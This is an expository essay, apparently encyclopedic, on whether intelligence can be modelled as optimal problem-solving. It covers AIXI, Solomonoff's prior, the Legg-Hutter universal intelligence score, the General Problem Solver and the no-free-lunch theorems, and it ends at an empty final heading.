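# Whether intelligence can be modelled as optimal problem-solving across all domains

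## What does it mean to call intelligence optimal problem-solving?

Intelligence is the mental ability to reason, learn, plan and solve problems. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition, but many of those who compare minds with machines judge intelligence by how many problems a person or program can solve and how hard those problems are. An idealised version of this view treats intelligence as a single power to find the best solution to any problem, and assumes that each increase in this power makes the next one easier, with no ceiling. This version comes up mostly in discussions of superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than people, or groups of experts, across almost all tasks of human interest.

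Problem-solving is only one proposed definition of intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six: IQ test scores, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and prediction. Chen finds that none is widely accepted and prefers a seventh, which combines accurate prediction with the ability to benefit from it. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen asks whether each definition is satisfactory (close to ordinary use, exact, simple, and fruitful for science) rather than whether it is true. "Intelligence is optimal problem-solving" should be judged the same way. Nobody can refute it as a stipulation, but it becomes open to refutation once someone adds that an optimal problem-solver could exist, or that real machines are on their way to becoming one.

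### Three claims in one picture

The view of intelligence as optimal problem-solving contains three claims that people seldom separate. The first is that a mind can solve each problem as well as any method could (optimality). The second is that one mind can do this in every domain (generality). The third is that gains in problem-solving ability lead to further gains without end (unlimited compounding).

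A system can be optimal without being general. A program that stores the best reply to every position in noughts and crosses never loses, however intelligent its opponent, but it cannot add two numbers. The reverse is also possible if generality only means doing well in every domain, rather than as well as possible. An ordinary adult can cook, drive, argue and keep accounts, but is nowhere near the best possible performer at any of them.

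Compounding requires neither optimality nor generality. Suppose a program can only design computer chips, and runs on the chips it designs. Each better chip lets it examine more designs, so each improvement helps it find the next, even though it may never find the best chip. Optimality and generality together leave very little room for compounding. A mind that already does as well as any rival could on a fixed budget of time and hardware would gain nothing from rewriting itself, and could improve only with a bigger budget. Improvement can also continue forever and still have a limit. A score that closes half the remaining distance to 100 in every round (50, 75, 87.5 and so on) keeps rising but never reaches 100.

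### The working vocabulary

Testing these claims requires more precise terms. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) uses "agent" for anything that observes and acts, so a person, a thermostat and a chess program all qualify. The environment is whatever the agent observes and acts upon. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), divides the environment into dynamics and a reward function. The dynamics determine how the situation changes, over time and in response to actions, and how much of it the agent perceives. The reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each combination of action and change, and the more reward the agent collects, the better it does. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations and actions. For a chess player, the environment is the board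 and the opponent, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and a policy specifies the player's next move after every possible sequence of moves.

In computer science, a problem is a class of questions, such as sorting lists into alphabetical order, and an instance is one question from that class, such as sorting a particular list. Testing a method requires the whole class, because for any single instance there is a program that solves it perfectly by only printing the right answer.

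An algorithm is a finite set of exact instructions for getting from an instance to an answer. Mathematicians define what algorithms can do using the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols, one at a time, on an endless tape. It is very slow, but it can carry out every algorithm that anyone has devised. A problem is computable if some Turing machine stops with the correct answer on every instance, and an environment is computable if a Turing machine could simulate it.

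The amount of computation an algorithm needs varies from one instance of a problem to the next. The worst case is the most computation it needs for any instance of a given size. The average case is the mean over all instances, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities can come from a prior, which is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns to the possibilities before seeing any evidence.

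One proposal is that a reasoner who knows nothing should favour simple possibilities and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference computer. The string "01" written out a million times has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Hutter credits Ray Solomonoff with the prior that gives simple environments more weight than complex ones.

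### Finding one item among a million

The word "optimal" depends on much of this vocabulary, as a guessing game shows. One player picks an item from a list of 1,048,576, and the other must identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If every item is equally likely, the best plan is to ask whether the item is in the first half of the list, then keep halving what remains. This takes exactly 20 questions, because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰.

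No plan, not even a superintelligence's, can guarantee success with fewer than 20 questions. Nineteen questions allow only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 different patterns of answers, so some items would share a pattern and the questioner could not tell them apart.

Now suppose the questioner knows that the other player picks one favourite item half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. Asking about the favourite first ends the game after one question half the time. Otherwise 1,048,575 items remain, and repeatedly halving them takes about 20 more questions. The average is about ½ × 1 + ½ × 21 = 11 questions.

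| Plan | Average if all items are equally likely | Average if one item has probability ½ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the list every time | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Ask about the favourite, then halve | about 21 | about 11 | 21 |

Neither plan is always better. Halving is better if the items are equally likely, and it is better in the worst case whatever the prior. Asking about the favourite is much better on average if that item really is far more likely than the others.

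The best achievable score also depends on the budget. A questioner with only ten questions can name the right item in about one game in a thousand if all items are equally likely, and in slightly more than half of games if there is a favourite. If the rules allow only questions of the form "is it this one?", the equal-probability game takes about half a million questions on average, whatever order the questioner follows. "Optimal" therefore has a clear meaning only once someone states the problems, their weights and the budget. It then means scoring at least as well as any rival.

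Intelligence also gives a player no advantage in the item-by-item game. Newell and Simon argued more generally, in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), that if solutions are scattered at random, so that no information could guide a search, no system can show more intelligence than another in looking for them, though one may have better luck. Intelligence requires order in the problem and some means of detecting and using it.

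### The General Problem Solver

Around 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw built a program named the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they described in a conference paper printed in *Computers and Automation* (1959). GPS worked on any problem that could be stated in terms of objects and operators, which turn one object into another. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic, they are formulas and rules of inference.

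GPS's main technique was means-ends analysis. The program compared its current object with the target object and picked out the most important difference. It then looked up an operator that affects differences of that kind and set a subgoal of applying it. If the operator did not fit the object, making it fit became a further subgoal. In one demonstration, GPS started from the formula "R, and if not P then Q" and had to derive "Q or P, and R". R was on the wrong side, so the program swapped the two sides. The connective was also wrong, so it rewrote "if not P then Q" as "P or Q". Finally, it swapped P and Q. GPS used the same method to prove the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, with 33 goals and subgoals.

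Newell, Shaw and Simon called GPS "general" because it reused the same rules of thumb in different subjects. People still had to supply the objects and operators and rank the differences by importance. They explicitly disclaimed optimality, writing that heuristics seldom guarantee success. GPS therefore aimed only for generality, and only across problems that someone had already put into formal terms.

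GPS handled small puzzles but failed on problems with large search spaces. If every step offers ten options, there are a million possible six-step sequences and a trillion twelve-step ones. In *Computers and Automation*, its three designers described problem-solving as a battle between selection techniques and an exponentially expanding space. They added a planning method, in which GPS first solved a simplified version of the problem and then used that solution as a guide to the real one. With ten options per step, splitting one twelve-step search into two six-step searches cuts a trillion sequences to two million. But a plan could be worthless, as the first one was in their worked example, and most problems outside formal puzzles have far too many branches for such general rules to prune.

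By the time of their lecture, Newell and Simon classed means-ends analysis among the "weak methods", which slow the exponential growth of a search without preventing it. They had also come to believe that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". Simon called accepting a good-enough answer "satisficing". Their best evidence came from chess, where programs of the day searched as many as a million branches, while grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred and played better. The grandmasters relied on stored knowledge, which Newell and Simon estimated at about 50,000 familiar patterns.

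In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) recalls a growing belief, from about 1965, that the essence of intelligence lay in large amounts of specific knowledge and not in search. That belief contributed to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that held detailed knowledge of a single field. Newell, who admits to being a partisan in this history, doubts that the change was a revolution, since the knowledge-heavy programs still used search whenever their problems were hard. The 1976 lecture described brute-force search as an unpromising route to good chess, yet by Newell's later account, highly successful programs had appeared by 1975 that examined a million positions per move. Which method was better depended on how much computing each player could do, just as the best plan in the guessing game depends on the number of questions allowed.

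### Who uses the picture

Hardly anyone defends all three claims literally. Those who come closest use optimality and generality as an upper bound. Hutter expects any model of human intelligence to be messy, but holds that ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence and that mathematics can describe this behaviour completely. He formalises it as AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run, and suggests that researchers treat practical methods as approximations to it.

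Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, put AIXI at the top of a scale of universal intelligence, far above people and present machines. Hutter devised this measure with Shane Legg, also a co-author of the report. It averages success over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones, and so has the same three parts as the guessing game. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised algorithm may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, since AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the set grows broad enough. They are also cautious about compounding. They call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising with the quantity that grows, a strong assumption, and note that friction in finite systems usually bends such curves into an S.

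This picture of intelligence has more influence as a tacit assumption than as an explicit claim. The philosopher Toby Ord has remarked that writers on superintelligence tacitly assume omniscience. People who make this assumption go straight from "this system would be far more intelligent than we are" to "this system would find a way", without asking whether a way exists or whether anyone could find it with the information and computing power available. Genewein and colleagues reject this inference. They think that even progress far beyond the human level would not make it certain that AI could cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state.

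## Can a best possible general agent be defined?

The guessing game has a best plan because its rules fix the problems, their weights and the budget. Hutter's AIXI fixes the same three things on the largest scale, with no limit on computation. It combines Solomonoff's theory of predicting data from an unknown source with Richard Bellman's theory of planning decisions under known odds.

### Predicting with every program at once

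Solomonoff's theory starts from a universal Turing machine U, a machine that can run any program. Suppose U receives coin tosses in place of a program. Most of the time nothing useful comes out, but now and then the tosses happen to spell a working program. The chance that they spell a particular program p is 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. That is 1 in 1,024 for a ten-bit program and 1 in 8,192 for a thirteen-bit one. The prior probability of a string x is the total chance that U's output begins with x:

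M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

The shortest programs contribute most of the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. To predict the next symbol, a reasoner divides the prior probability of the string with that symbol added by that of the string seen so far. In effect, this eliminates every program that has printed a wrong symbol and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged.

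In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give an example from IQ tests. Asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, so the data alone are not enough to choose between the two rules. Solomonoff's prior gives weight to both, but much more to the shorter one.

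This works very well for pure prediction. Hutter (2009) explains in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that the predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable probability distribution. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) prove that the expected squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all future steps, is at most K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the complexity of the true source μ. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is 693.

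The choice of U hardly matters here. Any other universal machine can run U's programs with a translator. A 100-bit translator adds at most 100 bits to any complexity, and so at most 69 to the bound.

### From prediction to action

An agent also has to choose, and its choices affect what it sees next. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, therefore considers programs that read the agent's actions and print observations and rewards in reply. AIXI gives each such program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) and selects its action in cycle k by a single formula:

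aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) {rₖ + … + rₘ} · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for action, observation and reward, k for the current cycle, and m for the agent's last cycle. The parentheses after each operation show what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The rightmost sum adds up the weights of all programs q that reproduce the history so far and then produce one particular future, given particular future actions. The braces hold the total reward in that future. Further left, each Σ averages over the observations and rewards that might follow an action, and each max selects the best action at that point. The argmax returns the action that leads to the highest average.

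Suppose AIXI has two buttons and ten cycles left, and only two programs still fit its history. Under both, the left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button always gives 1 under the first program and 0 under the second. The first program is two bits longer, so it has a quarter of the other's weight, which makes its probability 0.2. Pressing left every time yields a total reward of 5. Pressing right once and then using whichever button is better yields 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (9 × 0.5) = 5.6 on average, so AIXI tries the right button without needing a separate rule for curiosity. With only three cycles left, the same experiment would yield 1.4 on average, compared with 1.5 for always pressing left, so AIXI would skip it.

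Hutter wrote in 2003 that there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In 2009, however, he wrote that a convincing notion of optimality was still lacking. The difficulty was finding one that was strong enough to be interesting but that some agent could still satisfy.

### A score for every agent

Universal intelligence, or the Legg-Hutter score, uses the same weights to capture an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is

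Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

Here π is the agent's policy and Υ (upsilon) is its score. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The formula does not depend on how the agent works internally, so it applies equally to a person, a program or a coin toss.

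Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because E is infinite. (Under the no-free-lunch theorems, all methods tie anyway when every possible problem counts equally.) They weighted environments by complexity rather than difficulty, and the two can differ. An intricate environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is complex but trivially easy. They also capped total reward at 1, so they did not have to choose a discount rate, which would set how much early rewards count relative to late ones. That balance now depends on how each environment distributes its rewards.

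Suppose only two environments exist, A and B. A specialist scores 1 in A and 0 in B, and a generalist scores 0.6 in both.

| Complexities | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| A = 2, B = 4 | 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 0 = 0.25 | 0.6 × (1/4 + 1/16) = 0.1875 |
| A = 4, B = 2 | 1/16 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.0625 | 0.6 × (1/16 + 1/4) = 0.1875 |

The specialist leads in the first row and the generalist in the second, but only the complexities have been swapped, and using a different reference computer could swap them. If A is a card game, for example, its program is shorter on a computer with a built-in command for shuffling than on a computer without one. A 100-bit translator barely affected prediction, but it can change the weight of an environment by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

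AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises this average. Genewein and colleagues state that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although AIXI does not collect the most reward in every environment. Legg and Hutter accept that the better agent may do worse in a given case. In one of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn, and the player keeps each one by answering "yes". An intelligent player soon says "yes" every time. In the thirteenth round, saying "yes" gets the player shot, so only someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern survives.

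The weights themselves are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the formula. The objection has some force, because the razor is advice about which explanation to prefer when several fit the evidence, and it does not follow that performance in simple environments should count for more when comparing two agents.

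### An agent that stops looking

An agent can have a high average across environments and still never find the best action in the one it is actually in. In the two-button case, suppose the program under which the right button gives a reward of 1 is four bits longer than the other program. Its probability is then 1/17. With m cycles left, testing the right button is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 1/(m + 1). For ten cycles the threshold is 1/11, so AIXI presses the left button in all ten. If the right button does give 1, AIXI gets a total reward of 5 instead of a possible 10. Pressing the left button cannot reveal the mistake, because it gives 0.5 under both programs.

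A longer life does not necessarily help, because agents with no fixed lifespan usually discount the future, counting each reward for less the later it comes. If rewards shrink by 5% per cycle, an agent looks only about 20 cycles ahead, however long it lives. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would nevertheless come to do as well as possible on average in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) report in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Veness and colleagues still wrote that AIXI will learn an accurate model of its environment and then act optimally, but it learns to predict only the results of the actions it takes, which can differ a great deal from the results of the actions it avoids.

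Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent could do better. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero in every environment, and weakly so if only the gap's average over time does. No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments when the discount function is computable.

The proof uses two actions, up and down. In the first environment, up always gives a reward of ½ and down gives none, so a policy that becomes optimal must stop making long runs of down after some time T. The second environment is the same, except that a long enough run of down after T unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. The policy never makes such a run, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and gets at most ½, while another policy could expect at least ¾.

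No computable agent can meet even the weak standard. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that runs the policy's program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 1 for any other action and 0 for the predicted one. The policy therefore always receives 0, although the maximum reward is 1.

Some uncomputable policies meet the weak standard if the agent looks a fixed distance ahead, but none do under one discounting rule that makes the agent look ahead in proportion to its age. Legg and Hutter had found a nearly identical rule appealing, since people of age k seldom plan for more than the next k years. But for an agent this farsighted, each serious experiment takes up a fixed share of its life so far, and the resulting loss never becomes negligible. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that may always fall slightly short of the best value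 but comes within any chosen margin of it in the long run.

The value of eventual optimality is also doubtful. Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation, so an agent that has entered a trap with no exit and no reward counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter (2015) add in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that BayesExp, an agent that does meet the weak standard, has to take actions that by its own estimate are very probably harmful or dangerous. An agent may never correct its mistakes if it avoids such risks, but it may not survive taking all of them.

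### Rigging the reference computer

Leike and Hutter object mainly to the choice of U, the universal Turing machine that determines the agent's prior. In prediction, data arrive regardless of what the reasoner does, and they gradually correct a bad prior. An agent's prior influences its actions, which help determine what data it receives, so a bad enough prior can prevent the agent from getting the data that would correct it.

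Leike and Hutter demonstrate this with what they call a dogmatic prior. It takes any computable policy, however bad, and adds one environment to the usual mixture. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly as the rest of the mixture predicts. Once the agent departs from it, the environment gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. If the added environment outweighs the ordinary mixture by 100 to 1, the expected reward for departing is at most 1/101, even if the ordinary mixture predicts a perfect reward. AIXI therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Following the policy never makes hell less probable, because both parts of the mixture predict the same events. For example, if the task is to predict bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

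The prior is still universal in the technical sense, since every computable environment keeps some weight. The consequences for the Legg-Hutter score are severe:

- An AIXI built on a rigged reference computer can score arbitrarily close to the lowest value that any agent gets on an ordinary one.
- If the measure is rigged and not the agent, an ordinary AIXI scores close to 0 while some other agent scores close to 1.
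- Every computable policy, including one that does nothing, scores close to the maximum on some reference computer.

Admitting only computers that translate easily into each other is a natural defence, but it excludes little. In the 100-to-1 case, the rigged machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Translating the other way takes a fixed number of bits plus the length of a description of the policy, which is short for a policy like "always press left". Measuring the length of translators also requires a trusted machine, so the original problem returns. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, and found that none exists. Hutter called the search for natural machines the most important open problem about universal induction, and probably the hardest.

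AIXI is Pareto optimal on any reference computer, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property doesn't make AIXI better than any other agent. If a rival differs from a given policy, there is a point at which they first act differently. Some computable environment leads them both to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good in every environment.

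### Uncomputable, and missing from its own world

No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that produces a given output means ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those may run indefinitely without any way to determine whether they will produce it. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, but in general no computation can confirm that it has found the shortest. The score is also impossible to compute exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that this makes it hard to build a practical test from it.

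Computable policies can come as close to the top score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a policy that follows a table of AIXI's actions for every possible history up to some length, then acts arbitrarily once discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible. But they prove only that the table exists. Someone would still have to fill it in, and the number of entries grows exponentially with the length of the histories.

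AIXI also cannot represent a world that contains an AIXI, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. It therefore gives no weight to the possibility that another agent like itself is present, and it treats its own workings as outside the world. A Bayesian learner is sure to converge on the truth only if it gives the truth some positive weight at the start. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and two AIXIs that play against each other do not meet it.

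Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* why simply adding the missing hypothesis doesn't fix this. Suppose two players each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and the first player's actual policy is missing from the second player's list. Adding it changes what the second player expects and therefore their best policy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Each addition can make another one necessary, unless someone finds a list that already contains the best policies for players who expect the policies on it.

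### Cheaper versions and a wider one

Hutter's answer to uncomputability is AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. Hutter proves that it is more intelligent, in a precise sense, than any other agent with those limits. But AIXItl needs about t × 2^l steps. For l = 100, the length of about a dozen typed characters, that is about 10³⁰ times as many steps as the other agents are allowed. Because AIXItl uses so much more computation, the theorem does not identify the best program for a given machine, which is the question of bounded optimality. Hutter could use Levin search to replace the factor 2^l with an added constant, but the constant is even larger.

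Veness and colleagues gave up the guarantee of optimality to build a program that can run. Exact planning has to examine every sequence of actions, observations and rewards. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible responses, looking ten steps ahead means examining 64¹⁰ sequences, about a billion billion. Their program samples some of these futures and concentrates on the promising ones, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. Instead of considering all computable environments, it uses a much smaller family of models that predict the next event from the most recent ones. Like AIXI, it gives more weight to simple models. The researchers report encouraging results in a variety of environments with chance events and hidden information. Their work shows that AIXI can inspire a working design, but not that the design inherits AIXI's optimality, which depends on the parts they replaced. Genewein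 and colleagues cite this work as progress, but also write that theory of this kind has not been the main driver of modern AI.

The gap in AIXI's world model can be filled more completely, at least in theory. Earlier researchers partly filled it with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device. This allowed the model to include other AIXI-like agents. Meulemans and colleagues also include the agent itself. Their agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and so predict their own actions along with everything else. The researchers prove that such agents can form consistent predictions of one another while still taking all computable universes into account.

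The repair makes "best" also depend on whether an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are identical copies of one program. An agent that counts only the effects of its action will defect, since it cannot influence the copy. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe treat their own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperate. The best action therefore differs between the two kinds of agent, even though the game and payoffs are the same. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the second approach partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation, and partly because it fits how current AI models make predictions.

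### What is left of "best possible"

Several of the objections to AIXI lose their force if it serves only as an upper bound. A bound does not have to run on a computer, and nobody has to want the agent that attains it. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which does not contain the plans for a modern engine. Once U is fixed, no person or machine can exceed AIXI's average. Solomonoff's predictor gives a similar limit for learning, because no other method makes fewer errors on average from the same data. AIXI starts without training data, so a fair comparison would be with a model's architecture and training method, or would give AIXI the model's training data first.

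The dependence on U is more serious, because it affects the bound itself. Each reference computer has its own best agent, and the best agent for one can be close to the worst for another. Genewein and colleagues concede that this may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This is a sensible way to get a useful prior, but that prior is only as universal as the data people chose to collect.

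"Best possible" still has an exact meaning. It is the highest expected reward over all computable environments, given unlimited computation, a stated reference computer and a stated way of weighing early rewards against late ones. The idea of a maximum of general intelligence is therefore coherent. But this maximum is an average over environments, whereas in the popular picture the agent is optimal on each problem separately. AIXI does not support that picture, and no agent that a computer could run can fit it, because for every such agent there is an environment that always rewards the action the agent does not take.

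Critics also object that average performance over all computable worlds has little to do with usefulness in this one. Genewein and colleagues find that strictly limiting the measure to tasks people care about would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. An alternative would be to keep every environment but give more weight to the relevant ones, which amounts to choosing a different reference computer.

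## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence?

AIXI outscores other agents only because universal intelligence gives some environments more weight than others. The no-free-lunch theorems show that when every possible problem counts equally, no method does better on average than any other, including blind guessing. Some AI researchers cite these theorems as proof that truly general intelligence is impossible.

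### The theorems for learning and search

Both theorems are about functions, which are tables that list one output for every input. A learner sees some rows and has to predict the others. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) scored learners only on the unseen rows and proved that no learner has an advantage when all functions count equally.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version. If there are k possible outputs and all functions are equally likely, every learner's expected error rate on unseen rows is

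(k − 1)/k

For yes-or-no outputs this is ½, the same as for a coin toss. Each unseen row is equally likely to contain any output, whatever the other rows contain, so the training data give no information about it.

This result depends on counting every wrong answer as one error. Suppose instead that the outputs are 0 and 1 and the penalty is the square of the error. A learner that always predicts ½ gets a penalty of ¼ each time, while one that predicts 0 or 1 gets an average penalty of ½. Wolpert had noted in a 1995 preprint that learners can differ under such a rule. But the learner that predicts ½ gets its lower penalty without having any more information about the unseen rows than the others.

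In search, the whole table starts out hidden, and the searcher uncovers one row at a time to find a high or low output. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume finite numbers of inputs and outputs and count only looks at new rows. Their main theorem is that

Σ P(d | f, m, a), summed over all functions f, is the same for every search method a

Here d is a particular sequence of outputs, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a obtains that sequence in its first m evaluations of f. Any measure of success that depends only on these outputs therefore has the same average over all functions for every method. For example, a method that always moves to the highest neighbouring point finds a maximum no faster, on average, than one that always moves to the lowest. If one method does better than another on some functions, it does worse on average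 on the rest, which is why Wolpert and Macready speak of "no free lunch".

### The smallest case

Three points in a row, each with a value of 0 or 1, can illustrate the no-free-lunch theorems. There are 2³ = 8 possible functions. One searcher starts at the left end and another at the right, and each stops when it finds a 1 or runs out of points.

| Values (left, middle, right) | Looks when starting at the left | Looks when starting at the right |
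|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of all eight | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Each searcher needs 14 looks in total, or 1.75 per function. A more flexible plan, such as starting in the middle and then choosing a side, also averages 1.75, because whatever a searcher has seen so far, each remaining point has a 1 in exactly half of the functions that are still possible. Learners have the same problem. If the left and middle values are both 0, the function is either 0, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1, and any prediction for the right-hand point is correct for only one of them.

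Four of the functions never decrease from left to right: 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. If we keep only these, starting at the left takes 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9 looks, an average of 2.25. Starting at the right takes 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, an average of 1.5, because if there is a 1 anywhere, there is one at the right end. On the four functions left out, starting at the left takes 5 looks and starting at the right takes 8, which cancels the three looks saved on the first four.

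According to *A No-Free-Lunch theorem for non-uniform distributions of target functions* (2004), all search methods tie on every measure of performance over a set of equally weighted functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if rearranging the values of any function in it always gives a function that is also in the set. The four non-decreasing functions fail this test, since rearranging 0, 0, 1 can give 0, 1, 0, which is not in the set. The three functions with a single 1 pass it, and every search order needs two looks on average to find that 1.

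Few sets are closed under permutation. The eight functions form 255 non-empty sets, of which 15 are closed. With four points, 31 of 65,535 are.

### From the theorems to "no general intelligence"

The argument against general intelligence can be set out as follows:

1. If all functions count equally, every method has the same average score.
2. A general intelligence would face all functions, each equally likely.
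3. A general intelligence would have to beat blind guessing on average over the functions it faces.
4. Therefore, no general intelligence can exist.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Wolpert and Macready proved the claim about average scores, at least for the kinds of score they considered, and beating blind guessing is a modest requirement. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on the premise that all functions are equally likely.

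If that premise were true, experience would be useless for prediction. Lattimore and Hutter point out that even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one. Nearly all functions would also have no pattern. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give a bound which implies that, for a random table of yes-or-no answers, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the table could print it is at most 1 in 524,288. Most of the real datasets they tested had much shorter descriptions than random ones would.

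Some inputs are also far more likely than others. In a worst-case version of the learning theorem, every learner fails on some task unless the number of training examples is comparable to the number of possible inputs. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) shows that far fewer examples can be enough if most of the probability falls on a small share of the inputs. If a camera could produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different images but in practice produces only about a million, all equally often, the number of examples needed depends on the million images it does produce.

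Wolpert and Macready, who devised the theorems, wrote that the problems people actually face certainly don't have equal probabilities. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating the assumption of equal probabilities, which is a tool for proving other results.

A method's successes on some functions can be offset by failures too small to notice on the others. Suppose that one yes-or-no function in a million has a pattern, and that a learner predicts all of these perfectly. Its average over all functions must be 50%, so its accuracy on the patternless ones is 49.99995%. Wolpert and Macready allow for one method to beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose very slightly on many more.

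### What remains of the argument

Rejecting equal probabilities does not show which method to use. Wolpert stresses that if all probability distributions over functions count equally, every search method ties again. In the three-point case, starting at the right is better for functions that never decrease, but starting at the left is better for those that never increase. A searcher who knows only that the functions have some kind of order therefore has no reason to prefer either end.

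Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several methods on held-back data and adopts the one that does best. A rival using "anti-cross-validation" adopts the one that does worst. The two scientists perform equally well on average over all possible functions. Wolpert doubts that any scientist would prefer the rival's procedure, but notes that nobody has managed to write down the assumption that makes it inferior.

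*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a toy model of evolution to show that past success can't supply this assumption. Inputs and answers are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and each creature has a fixed answer to each input. It survives a day only if its answer equals that day's input. Suppose the inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained every possible set of answers equally often, all survivors answer those three inputs correctly, but only one in 19 will survive a new input on the fourth day, the same fraction as in the original population. Selection can improve survival on new inputs only if some sets of answers were more common than others from the start.

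A weaker conclusion is correct. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that general learning can only be defined relative to a distribution over tasks, so anyone who claims that a system is general is assuming something about the tasks it will face. That assumption should be stated, and AIXI's definition includes it as a prior. The theorems would threaten general intelligence in practice only if different domains required incompatible assumptions, and they do not show whether this is so.

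### Is a preference for simplicity enough?

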